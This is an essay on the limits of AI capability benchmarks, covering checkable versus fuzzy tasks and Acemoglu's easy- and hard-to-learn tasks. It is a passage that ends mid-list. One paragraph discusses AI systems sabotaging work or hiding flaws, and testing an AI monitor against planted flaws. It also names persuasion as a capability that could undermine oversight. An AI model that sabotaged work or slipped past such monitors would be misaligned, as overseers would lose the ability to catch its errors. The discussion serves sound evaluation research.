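# Choosing which AI capabilities to measure when tasks lack objective metrics or clear feedback

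## How tests of AI support conclusions about untested work

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores the results and reports a number, which others use to decide whether to buy the system, release it or restrict it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Benchmarking dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA settled on narrow, concrete problems, with public data for building systems and unseen data for testing them. Benchmarks have influenced the direction of the field ever since. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a poor result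 on a DARPA speech benchmark in 1987 to a long slump in funding, and a win by a wide margin on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 to the revival of neural networks.

Most of these tests use tasks that a program can score. Much of the work people want from AI systems is harder to score, because people disagree about what counts as success, or because success depends on circumstances or shows only years later. Conclusions about that work currently come largely from the tests that are easy to score.

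### Task, grader, score and claim

An evaluation has four parts. The task is what the system has to do, including the tools and information it gets. The grader is the program, person or other AI model that assigns the score. The score is usually the share of tasks the system got right. The claim is what somebody concludes from the score.

Ideally, a grader scores a system's answers against ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the true outcome. In MNIST, a classic benchmark of small grey images of handwritten digits, the ground truth for each image is the digit, and a line of code can compare it with the system's answer. Often no such answer exists, or it is impractical to get, so the grader uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the outcome one cares about. For example, a school that judges its teaching by exam results is using a proxy.

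The step from score to claim is easy to overlook, because a score looks like a thermometer reading. But a score counts as evidence of a capability only for someone who already has a theory of what being capable at the task amounts to, as Jo and Wilson argued in *Position* (2025). Freiesleben and Zezulka put the same thought in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measurement on a set of models F, I is the inference someone wants to draw, and A stands for the extra assumptions that inference needs. A very modest inference is that a system would do about as well on further tasks from the same source. This inference is justified if the test tasks are independent of the system (for instance, its developer has not trained it on them), are drawn independently from one population, and are numerous enough.

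Predicting an AI's performance on untested tasks from its performance on tested ones is extrapolation. This is easier to justify when both sets of tasks come from the same source. Claims about a different kind of task need stronger assumptions, which evaluators often leave unstated. Official guidance doesn't always help. For example, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

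### A software maintenance job

A hypothetical company sells a booking program and is considering an AI system for the maintenance work that a small team of engineers does now. This work consists of fixing bugs, reviewing designs and deciding what to build next.

A customer reports that a program shows the wrong date in leap years. The engineers already have automated tests for this bug, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. The AI system changes the code, and the tests pass or fail within seconds. This is a checkable task, meaning that someone can score the result reliably and with little effort.

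Design review, by contrast, has no answer key. If an engineer proposes moving all customer records into a new kind of database, the AI system has to say whether the plan is sound. A senior engineer could read the plan and the review and judge whether the review caught the serious problems, but that takes a highly paid person an afternoon, and another senior engineer might disagree.

The company must also decide what to build. It could spend next year on a phone app or on rebuilding its payment system. If it builds the app and sales rise two years later, the cause may be the app or a competitor's bankruptcy. The company also never finds out what rebuilding the payment system would have achieved.

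Design reviews and product decisions are fuzzy tasks. The term comes from *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the work met it. Economists make a related distinction between tasks that are easy and hard to learn from observation. Fuzziness comes in degrees, and even the leap-year bug is partly fuzzy. One response to the post took the view of an engineer who keeps live systems running. That engineer wants to know whether a change will break later and set off an alarm at two in the morning, which tests that finish in seconds can't show.

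### Which tasks end up in a test

An evaluator measuring how well the system does this job will start with bugs, because the company has records of plenty of them, many come with tests, and a run costs almost nothing. The evaluator might add a few design reviews if a senior engineer has time to grade them, but will probably leave out product decisions.

Test sets include tasks partly because somebody can grade them, so the tested tasks are not a random sample of the work an AI system would do. A decision to deploy or restrict the system, however, concerns all of that work. Collecting more tasks of the same kind doesn't fix this. For example, testing the system on ten thousand more bugs would give a very precise estimate of how well it fixes bugs, but not of how well it does other work.

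Leading AI benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to score. The best-known chart in the field, from the non-profit evaluation organisation METR, tracks the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) observes that this measure, like most AI benchmarks, relies on tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". At work, Lee points out, tasks are connected to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well. Lee is making a general observation and did not count benchmarks, but a review in the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* reached a similar conclusion. It found that most of the benchmarks used by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic focus on easily scored tasks like coding tests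 and factual questions, and neglect collaborative or conversational uses.

The main reason is the time and money that testing takes. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), benchmarks have usually used text-only tasks that expert humans can do in several hours and whose output is easy to grade. Relaxing any of these limits takes more time and money. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar case for automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents draft guidance from January 2026. It says they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, although they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

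This does harm mainly if AI systems are better at checkable work than at fuzzy work, and the way they are trained gives a reason to suspect that they are. Developers train current systems partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a good score on a task. The tasks that are easiest to test are therefore also the easiest to train on. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

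*benchmarking real work* suggests that existing benchmarks may overestimate ability on long projects, because a larger share of a long project is fuzzy. Its evidence that models do worse on fuzzy work is mostly what it calls common lore, strong results in mathematics and other verified tasks, and anecdote. It also acknowledges that a large enough task with a clear goal forces a system to set priorities and manage resources, so a checkable test may measure some of the fuzzy skills.

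### Three mistakes to keep apart

An evaluator can get a claim about the maintenance job wrong by measuring the wrong capability, measuring the right one badly, or extrapolating too far from a good measurement.

Measuring the wrong capability is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave a rule of thumb in a 2025 call for proposals: high scores should go with high real-world performance in the domain, and low scores with poor performance. Suppose the company reads the bug score as the share of bugs its engineers will no longer have to fix. METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how much a test score can differ from the share of work that is ready to use. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model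 passed tests written by the projects' human maintainers 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found that none could be added to the project without changes. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. For solutions that had passed the maintainers' tests, the researchers' rough, subjective estimate of the repair time was 26 minutes on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the maintainers had taken to do the same work themselves.

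The maintainers' tests checked whether the core function worked. Reading the score as a rate of finished, usable work confuses one capability with another. The study is small, the model is old, and both projects have very high standards, so the figures illustrate the mistake but provide little evidence about today's systems. Higher scores don't remove the mistake. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines widely used benchmarks for AI agents, several of which use a fixed program as the grader. It argues that for those benchmarks, it is still an open question whether the program's rule captures the intended capability at all, and until someone assesses this, a score of 82% does not mean that the agent has 82% of the capability.

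A more familiar problem is measuring the right thing badly. One of the four solutions in METR's sample that passed the maintainers' tests turned out, on reading, to have missing or incorrect core functionality. Ground truth can also be faulty. Lee reports that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a standard benchmark of general knowledge, contain errors. Scoring rules can be flawed too. In the ImageNet contest, a system made five guesses per image and won the point if any of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A list with the right breed plus "tiger", "pirate" and "shovel" scores perfectly, while a list with two other breeds of schnauzer and a few things one might see in a street scores nothing.

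Now suppose the company has dealt with all of that. Its bug tests are accurate, and a fix that passes really is a finished fix. It can still go wrong by concluding that the system is good at software maintenance. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why the score cannot settle the matter. "Good at fixing bugs that come with tests" and "good at software maintenance" fit the results equally well, and come apart only on tasks that nobody has tested. More bugs of the same sort won't tell the two descriptions apart. Reynolds's own field of examples is law, where sellers of research tools advertised them as free of invented content on the strength of how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later found such content on more than 17% of queries. (Those sellers were extrapolating from a design, not from a score, but the leap is of the same kind.)

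Two good studies together don't necessarily support a conclusion about untested work either. Suppose one study shows that an AI system fixes bugs well, and another shows that senior engineers catch most of the errors in designs by junior colleagues. These studies don't establish that the engineers will catch the AI system's errors in design reviews, because neither study tested that and the system may make kinds of errors that junior colleagues don't. In Reynolds's terms, warrant for each of two inferences does not give warrant for the two combined.

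How far a test result applies to new work also depends on the question it is used to answer. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original procedure for collecting images, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. A company could therefore have relied on the old scores to choose between two systems, but not to judge whether either was good enough.

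Each problem needs a different fix. A test of the wrong capability needs replacing. A bad measurement needs a better grader, cleaner tasks or more tasks. An extrapolation that goes too far needs either some evidence from the untested work or a narrower claim, so spending more to refine the bug tests won't fix it.

### Why the choice matters for safety

A wrong conclusion costs the booking company money, and this risk is fairly common. Higher benchmark scores do not reliably mean that a system is better at knowledge work in practice, according to *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful systems are in the real world.

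Safety policy relies on the same kind of inference. Open Philanthropy describes "if-then commitments", under which developers agree to take steps such as pausing training or improving security if their systems reach certain levels of capability. These commitments depend on tests that can detect those levels, and several of the most important capabilities have no obvious score.

Suppose a laboratory oversees AI systems by using another AI system to look for sabotage or hidden flaws in their work. It can test the overseeing system by planting known flaws and counting how many the system finds. But the laboratory needs the system to find flaws nobody planted, and it has no list of those to check the results against. A good result on planted flaws is evidence about real ones only if the two are alike in the ways that make flaws hard to spot.

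Choosing a research direction is another kind of untested work, and much already depends on extrapolating to it from tests. In November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models themselves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm about runaway progress, and notes that it measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic also redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check much of it. Even if the figure is right, it would take a further argument to conclude that AI systems can run research by themselves, because running research includes deciding which experiments are worth doing, and whoever writes a well-specified test has already made that decision.

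Advice is hard to evaluate because its outcome depends partly on the person who takes it. A minister who asks an AI system how to respond to a crisis will follow some of the answer, ignore some and run into events that neither foresaw. Nobody observes what would have happened had the minister acted differently. Bad advice can be mistaken for bad luck over many such decisions, and advice that sounds good may score well with any grader who sees only the text.

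These gaps can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a system. A system that does well on checkable tasks may get responsibilities it can't handle. A system may also be more dangerous than its scores suggest, because some dangerous capabilities are hard to score too. One is persuasion, which Open Philanthropy lists among the capabilities relevant to undermining human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that performance varies with the particular examples and prompts in a test, which makes it difficult to show with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability.

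## Tasks that are easy or hard to learn from observation

Economists make a similar distinction between checkable and fuzzy tasks, and they offer a reason why AI might do worse on fuzzy ones. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years. He drew on a few experiments that showed large savings on particular tasks. Before applying those savings to the rest of the economy, he considered whether the tasks were typical and concluded that they were unusually easy for an AI system to learn.

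### Two conditions

In Acemoglu's sense, a task is easy to learn if it has a reliable, observable outcome metric and the link between action and outcome is simple. A task is hard to learn if success depends on many features of the situation and there is no clear outcome metric to learn from.

His simplest example of an easy task is boiling an egg. Anyone can cut the egg open and see whether the yolk is as runny as they wanted. The result depends mostly on the cooking time, and somewhat on the size of the egg and the altitude of the kitchen. A system could learn most of what it needs from a modest number of boiled eggs.

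Another example is verifying the identity of someone locked out of a computer system. Success means letting in the right people and nobody else, and a few facts settle most cases, such as whether the caller has the registered phone. This example is less clear than the egg, because genuine users who are turned away will complain but impostors who get in will not. The task meets the first condition only if break-ins are eventually discovered.

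Diagnosing a persistent cough meets neither condition. The cause may be asthma, acid reflux, a blood-pressure drug or something much rarer, and which one is likely depends on the patient's history, work and other illnesses. It is also hard to tell from the outcome whether the doctor was right, because many coughs clear up by themselves, and a patient who never comes back may have recovered or found another doctor.

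Easy-to-learn tasks are different from routine tasks, which economists usually define as tasks a worker can do by following explicit rules. Writing a short, well-known piece of code is easy to learn on Acemoglu's definition, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. But it isn't routine, because nobody has a rulebook for turning a request in English into a program. Screening job applicants against a fixed checklist is routine but hard to learn, because the employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

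The tasks that are easy for a system to learn from observation are not always the ones people find easy. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard, but checking the answer is trivial. Most people can comfort an upset colleague without any training, but it would be hard to say what a system should measure to learn how.

### Learning from outcomes and copying people

The reason outcomes matter so much is clearer in symbols. Let Z stand for the situation, X for what somebody does in it, and Y for the outcome. The outcome depends on both the action and the situation:

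Y = f(X, Z)

If the records include Y, a system can use them to estimate f. In a new situation, it can then pick the action with the best predicted outcome, which may be one that nobody in the records took.

If the records leave out Y, they show only what people chose to do in each situation:

X = G(Z)

A system can learn G from these records, which means learning to do what people would have done, but it can't learn f because the records don't show which decisions were good or bad.

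In the booking company's leap-year bug, Z is the faulty code and the customer's report, X is a change to the code, and Y is whether the tests pass. A system can try a thousand changes and learn from the ones that work. In a design review, Z is the plan for a new database, X is the reviewer's verdict, and Y is whether the company is better off some years later. The company may have hundreds of old reviews but almost no record of Y, so a system trained on those reviews learns to write reviews like those of the company's senior engineers.

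Suppose 60% of those engineers would correctly reject a certain kind of plan and 40% would approve it. A system that reproduces this mix of verdicts is right 60% of the time, the same as the average engineer. The company could do better by training the system only on the engineers who are usually right, but it would need Y to identify them.

### When only one condition holds

Acemoglu counts a task as easy only if it meets both conditions. A task can also meet just the first, just the second, or neither, which makes four kinds in all. Some of the examples here are his, and others come from the booking company.

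| | Simple link between action and outcome | Complex link between action and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable outcome** | Boiling an egg; fixing the leap-year bug | Predicting how a protein folds |
| **No observable outcome** | Choosing the colour of a "book now" button without counting clicks | Diagnosing a persistent cough; deciding what to build next |

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, that folds into a particular shape. Parts that sit far apart on the chain can affect each other, so the link between sequence and shape is complicated. But laboratories had spent decades measuring protein shapes and publishing the results. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, learned from those measurements. In a 2020 contest, its predictions came close to laboratory accuracy for many shapes that the organisers had not yet published.

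Acemoglu left such scientific advances out of his estimate because he thought they were unlikely to have large-scale effects within ten years. Protein folding fails the definition's simplicity condition, but AI still did extremely well at it because many outcomes had been recorded. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a system will do badly at a task just because the task is complicated. Choosing a button's colour is a very simple decision, but if the company doesn't count clicks, the system can't learn which colour works, however much it practises.

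### From missing outcomes to smaller savings

Acemoglu's argument about hard tasks runs as follows:

1. If a task has no observable outcome, an AI system has to learn it from what people do.
2. Without outcomes, nobody can tell which people are best at the task, so the system can't learn from the best alone.
3. The system's performance will therefore tend towards the human average, which limits the savings.
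4. The existing evidence on productivity comes mostly from easy-to-learn tasks.
5. Nobody should therefore apply the savings in that evidence directly to hard-to-learn tasks.

He then quantified this using a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics. The productivity gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used.

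For the share of tasks, Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of US work, weighted by wages. Another study found that firms could profitably automate about 23% of the computer vision tasks open to automation within ten years. Applying that 23% to all the affected work gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of the economy.

For the saving, he averaged two experiments. In one, by Noy and Zhang, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks about 40% faster. In the other, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour. The average is 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%:

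0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

This treats every affected task as easy to learn. When Acemoglu sorted the tasks, he judged that at most 73% of them were easy, which splits the 4.6% into 3.3% easy and 1.3% hard. He assumed that AI would save 7% of labour costs on the hard tasks, or 3.7% of total costs:

0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

(The rounded figures shown here give 0.52%. The published 0.53% comes from unrounded ones.)

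The 7% is about a quarter of the 27% for easy tasks. It is an assumption with no experiment behind it, and Acemoglu calls his assumptions speculative. But the total would stay small even if he were wrong about the hard tasks. If AI saved nothing on them, the total would be about 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on the easy ones, the total would go back to 0.66%. Even if AI removed the whole labour cost of the hard tasks, the total would only reach about 1.2%. Most of the pessimism in the forecast therefore comes from the 4.6% and the 27%.

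Other economists have put very different inputs into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Aghion and Bunel, whose median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Acemoglu also left out gains from new kinds of task and from better automation of work that machines already do. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), he said people were free to argue that the things he excluded matter a lot, or that his numbers for the rest are too modest.

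Evaluators can use the structure of his calculation without adopting his forecast. He had results on one kind of task and noticed that the work he cared about included another kind, so he discounted the results for that part by an amount he guessed.

### Whether imitation limits a system to the human average

AI systems no longer have to learn only by copying what people do. Developers also ask people which of two answers is better, train a model to predict those choices, and then train the system to produce answers that the model scores highly. More recently, they have used rubrics, written lists of criteria for a grader to apply. Both methods provide feedback on quality when nobody has observed an outcome.

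Training a system on people's preferences can make it better than the people it first imitated. People can often recognise a better summary than the one they would have written. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a model that had only imitated human summaries over the human-written ones 43% of the time. For a model a tenth of the size that was trained on judges' preferences, the figure was 61%.

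The best reply is that a preference is informative about the outcome only if the judge can see quality in the work itself. Someone judging a summary can read the original post, but someone judging a design review would have to foresee how the database will behave in three years. Stiennon and colleagues also found that when they optimised a model too hard for predicted preferences, people began to like its summaries less. Acemoglu's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Where outcomes are missing, a system can learn what its graders can recognise, which may be anywhere from no more than the average person can do to much more.

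Developers can sometimes identify experts even when a task lacks clear feedback. For example, a hospital can test its doctors on old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and developers can pay whoever does best to write training examples. This helps if doctors who do better on the old cases also tend to do better on unresolved ones.

A system that only imitates people may still outperform the average person it learned from, because individual errors can cancel out. Suppose three doctors each choose correctly between two diseases 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right 78% of the time. A system trained on thousands of doctors can do something similar by giving the most common answer in each situation.

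In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed that a chess model can outplay the players it learned from. They trained the model to predict moves in games between players rated at most 1,000. When they made it choose its most likely moves more consistently, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Weak players make many bad moves, but they make different ones and have the good moves in common.

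Averaging does not correct mistakes that people share. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Marshall and Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. A system that took a majority vote among doctors in 1975 would have been wrong more consistently than the doctors were. The chess study found a similar limit. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the games. They could detect the first model's improvement only because chess games have winners. If an AI system became better than the booking company's engineers at reviewing designs, the company might have no way to tell.

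Average performance doesn't necessarily mean small savings, because a system that does average work for almost nothing could save a great deal of money. Acemoglu's best answer to this comes from his own experience with dictation software, which he has used since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. Inc. Russia reports that the makers of a recent version advertised 99% accuracy, but the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every message. When checking is expensive, it uses up much of the savings, as with a design review, which a senior engineer has to do again to check it properly.

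### Evidence from medical diagnosis

Acemoglu gives diagnosis as an example of a hard task, so studies of diagnosis come closest to testing his prediction.

AI systems have diagnosed difficult written cases far more accurately than the average doctor. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system began with a short description and had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. A system built on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, got about 80% right, while practising doctors averaged 20%.

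This result would be very surprising if AI performance generally tended towards the human average. But the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they couldn't look anything up or consult colleagues, as they would with a real patient of this kind. The cases also had published diagnoses, so they could be scored. That puts them in the top row of the table, although the table lists diagnosis in the bottom row. The study is good evidence that AI can outperform doctors on complex cases with a known answer, but much weaker evidence about how it would do on cases like a cough whose cause nobody ever establishes.

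*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who read the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

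The fall in errors is evidence against the idea that AI has little to offer on hard tasks. However, it depends on the opinion of doctors reading records, the kind of substitute for an outcome that researchers have to use when tasks are hard. The patients' answers are closer to the outcome people care about, but most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement would be difficult to detect.

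Results can also depend heavily on who uses the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Testing the models alone would therefore have been a very misleading way to predict how useful they were. The models in that study are old now, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for details they leave out.

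Together, the studies are evidence against the claim that AI is generally limited to the level of the average doctor. They support the weaker claim that results on cases with known answers don't transfer directly to patient care.

### What productivity experiments leave out

Acemoglu's remaining premise is that the evidence on productivity comes mostly from easy tasks. One of the two main experiments he relies on fits that description only loosely. Noy and Zhang asked people to write things like press releases and short reports, and other professionals graded the quality, but no one measured whether a press release had any effect.

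Those tasks were easy mainly because the instructions contained everything the writer needed, which is rare at work. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical difficulty of a task from its organisational difficulty, which arises when people have to find information, reconcile it or get permission before they can act. Its example is a human resources employee who has to work out the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of these sources may contradict each other.

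In Acemoglu's symbols, the employee has to go and find Z. This differs from a missing Y, because the start dates may have a correct answer that a lawyer could confirm. Both problems can make a system look better in a test than at work, and an evaluator can deal with the first by building a test in which the system has to collect the facts itself. Few tests do so. Barres and colleagues labelled 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 of them, or 23%, claimed to cover any of the six organisational features they looked for. Work with colleagues was almost absent. (Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data and tests to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in demand for new benchmarks.)

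So the premise is broadly right, but it shows only that we can't assume the savings found on easy tasks will be as large on hard ones. To conclude that they will be smaller, Acemoglu needs his claim about human averages, which is the weakest part of his argument.

### Knowing what to do with a correct answer

A system's correct diagnosis may not help anyone, because somebody still has to decide what to do about it. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) defines payoff judgement as the ability to choose the right action in a known situation, and models it with a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then looks for a treatment.

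Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is correct, and α the probability that the doctor can identify a treatment for the condition diagnosed. A treatment that follows a correct diagnosis brings a gain, and one that follows a wrong diagnosis does harm, so the harm enters as a negative number. If the doctor can't identify a treatment, nothing happens. The expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of the doctor's effort, is:

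α × [p × gain + (1 − p) × harm]

Suppose the gain is 100, the harm is −50, and an AI tool raises diagnostic accuracy from 70% to 90%. For a doctor who can always identify a treatment (α = 1), the expected benefit rises by 30, from 55 to 85. For a doctor who can do so only a fifth of the time (α = 0.2), it rises by 6, from 11 to 17.

A test of diagnosis measures p and leaves α out. This matters for Acemoglu's cough example, which combines two tasks, diagnosis and treatment. A scan or a biopsy may eventually reveal the cause, so a researcher can often score the diagnosis. The best treatment for this patient may remain unknown, because nobody can observe how the patient would have responded to a different one. It is easy to mistake a high score on diagnosis for a high score on both tasks.

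Agrawal and colleagues distinguish payoff judgement from opportunity judgement, the ability to notice that something could be improved in the first place. In their simplest model, a worker finds a chance to improve a product with probability γ, gains M from it, and carries on until no further chance turns up. The expected total is:

V = γM / (1 − γ)

A worker with γ = 0.5 can expect a total of M, and one with γ = 0.9 can expect 9M, so a tool that makes each improvement more valuable helps the second worker nine times as much. At the booking company, fixing a bug that a customer has reported raises M. Noticing an unreported problem, such as customers giving up halfway through a booking, depends on γ, and a test made of reported bugs can't measure that ability.

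The general version of the model allows generative AI to supply some of both kinds of judgement, so none of this implies that AI lacks judgement. The model gives evaluators a reason to test judgement separately, and to be careful not to credit a system with judgement that its user provided.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu has kept his forecast, though he concedes that the technology surprised him. In July 2026 he published an essay in *The Humanist Review*, which belongs to Microsoft AI, according to Rediff's *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'*. He still expects AI to replace about 5% of what people do within ten years and to add about 1.5% to GDP. According to Inc. Russia, he gets the 5% by assuming that firms will automate a quarter of the 20% of work that AI could do, so it is essentially the same estimate as the 4.6% he calculated in 2024. Business Today's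 *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* quotes him calling it "no more than a guesstimate".

He accepts that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. But he objects that the impressive results in programming and radiology come from laboratory settings where the context is clear, according to a Chinese translation of the essay, Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). In companies, he says, engineers spend a lot of time debugging AI-written code, and doctors combine AI tools badly with their own expertise, which makes the results worse. The Nairobi study suggests the opposite about doctors, at least for errors that other doctors can see in the records.

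He also emphasises how tasks fit together more. Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) summarises an interview in which he pointed out that an X-ray technician's job includes taking medical histories, organising documents and talking to other staff as well as processing images. A system could process images as well as the best technicians and still be unable to do the job.

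Not all of his public statements suggest small effects. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* reports that he told the American broadcaster CBS that AI could triple unemployment within ten years if nobody acts to prevent it. This is a warning about what could happen, whereas the 5% is a forecast, but there is still some tension between them.

The diagnosis studies count against his 2024 argument more than against the reasons he now stresses. A model that beats most doctors on written cases is strong evidence against a ceiling at the human average, but not against the claim that hospitals will struggle to use such a model well. Only studies of hospitals using one can test that claim.

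## Sorting jobs by whether success can be observed

Acemoglu's forecast depended on how much of the work that AI could affect is hard to learn. No statistics office counts that, so he estimated it from the task descriptions in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. Other researchers have used the same descriptions to predict which jobs AI will change and, more recently, to find the jobs that benchmarks leave out.

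### From a job to a list of tasks

O\*NET describes work at several levels of detail. Accountants, for example, belong to the family of business and financial occupations, and one of their tasks is preparing adjusting journal entries. Each task belongs to a single occupation, but the database also links most tasks to "detailed work activities" that different occupations can share, such as monitoring the performance of computer systems. The 2023 release had 1,016 occupations, 19,265 tasks and 2,087 of these activities, so rating activities instead of tasks means rating about a ninth as many items.

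The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay under compatible occupation codes. A researcher can multiply the number of workers in an occupation by their average pay to get its wage bill, then give more weight to work with a larger wage bill. This turns ratings of a few thousand short descriptions into an estimate for the whole economy, and any mistakes in the ratings carry over into the estimate.

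### Three ways of scoring a task

One of the earlier methods measured how suitable a task is for machine learning. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, had crowd workers rate 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements extend criteria that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell published in *Science* the year before. One criterion was that the task gives clear feedback and has clearly definable goals and metrics. Others were that large digital datasets exist, and that the task doesn't require long chains of reasoning or physical dexterity.

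This rubric includes something close to Acemoglu's first condition, an observable outcome, but averages it with the other criteria. If the statements count equally, changing one answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" lowers the score by 4/23, or about 0.17. That is small compared with the range of task scores, 2.38 to 4.48, so a task with poor feedback can still score highly if it does well on the other criteria.

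*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a worker needs to do it, without any loss of quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 both applied this definition and rated about 15% of US workers' tasks as exposed to the model alone, and between 47% and 56% when they included software built around it. The figure of 20% of US work in Acemoglu's calculation comes from these ratings.

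A task can count as exposed even if nobody can observe whether it succeeded, since a model can save time on press releases whose effects nobody measures. Requiring that quality not suffer doesn't solve this problem, because the annotators had to guess whether it would.

Only Acemoglu's own method was designed to separate easy-to-learn tasks from hard ones.

| | What gets a score | Who or what assigns it | What a high score means |
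|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2,069 work activities | Crowd workers | Machine learning of the time could probably do it |
| Eloundou and colleagues | O\*NET's tasks and activities | Human annotators and GPT-4 | A language model would save at least half the time |
| Acemoglu | 4,089 exposed tasks | A model trained on 500 hand labels | The outcome is observable and depends simply on the action |

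The three scores can conflict. Plasterers are among the five occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found least suitable for machine learning, although anyone can see whether a wall is flat. Credit authorisers are among the five most suitable, but Acemoglu's classifier rates interviewing credit applicants as very likely to be hard. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a suitability or exposure score to tell whether success is observable.

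### How Acemoglu sorted 4,089 tasks

Acemoglu began with 4,089 exposed tasks. Instead of labelling them all by hand, he used a model that predicts the label from the description, in four steps:

1. Pick out the verbs in each description, such as "maintain" or "interview".
2. Add the work activities that O\*NET links to the task.
3. Group descriptions on similar subjects into topic clusters, and record which cluster each task belongs to.
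4. Train a boosted-tree model on 500 tasks with hand-assigned labels, then apply it to the 4,089.

A decision tree sorts tasks using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a task's description contains the verb "maintain". A boosted-tree model combines many small trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It estimates the probability that each task is easy.

By wage bill, 72.6% of the exposed work came out as easy. This is the source of the 73% in his forecast. Three of the model's outputs give an idea of how it works:

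- Maintaining service records has a 0.98 probability of being easy.
- Interviewing credit applicants has a probability of 0.098.
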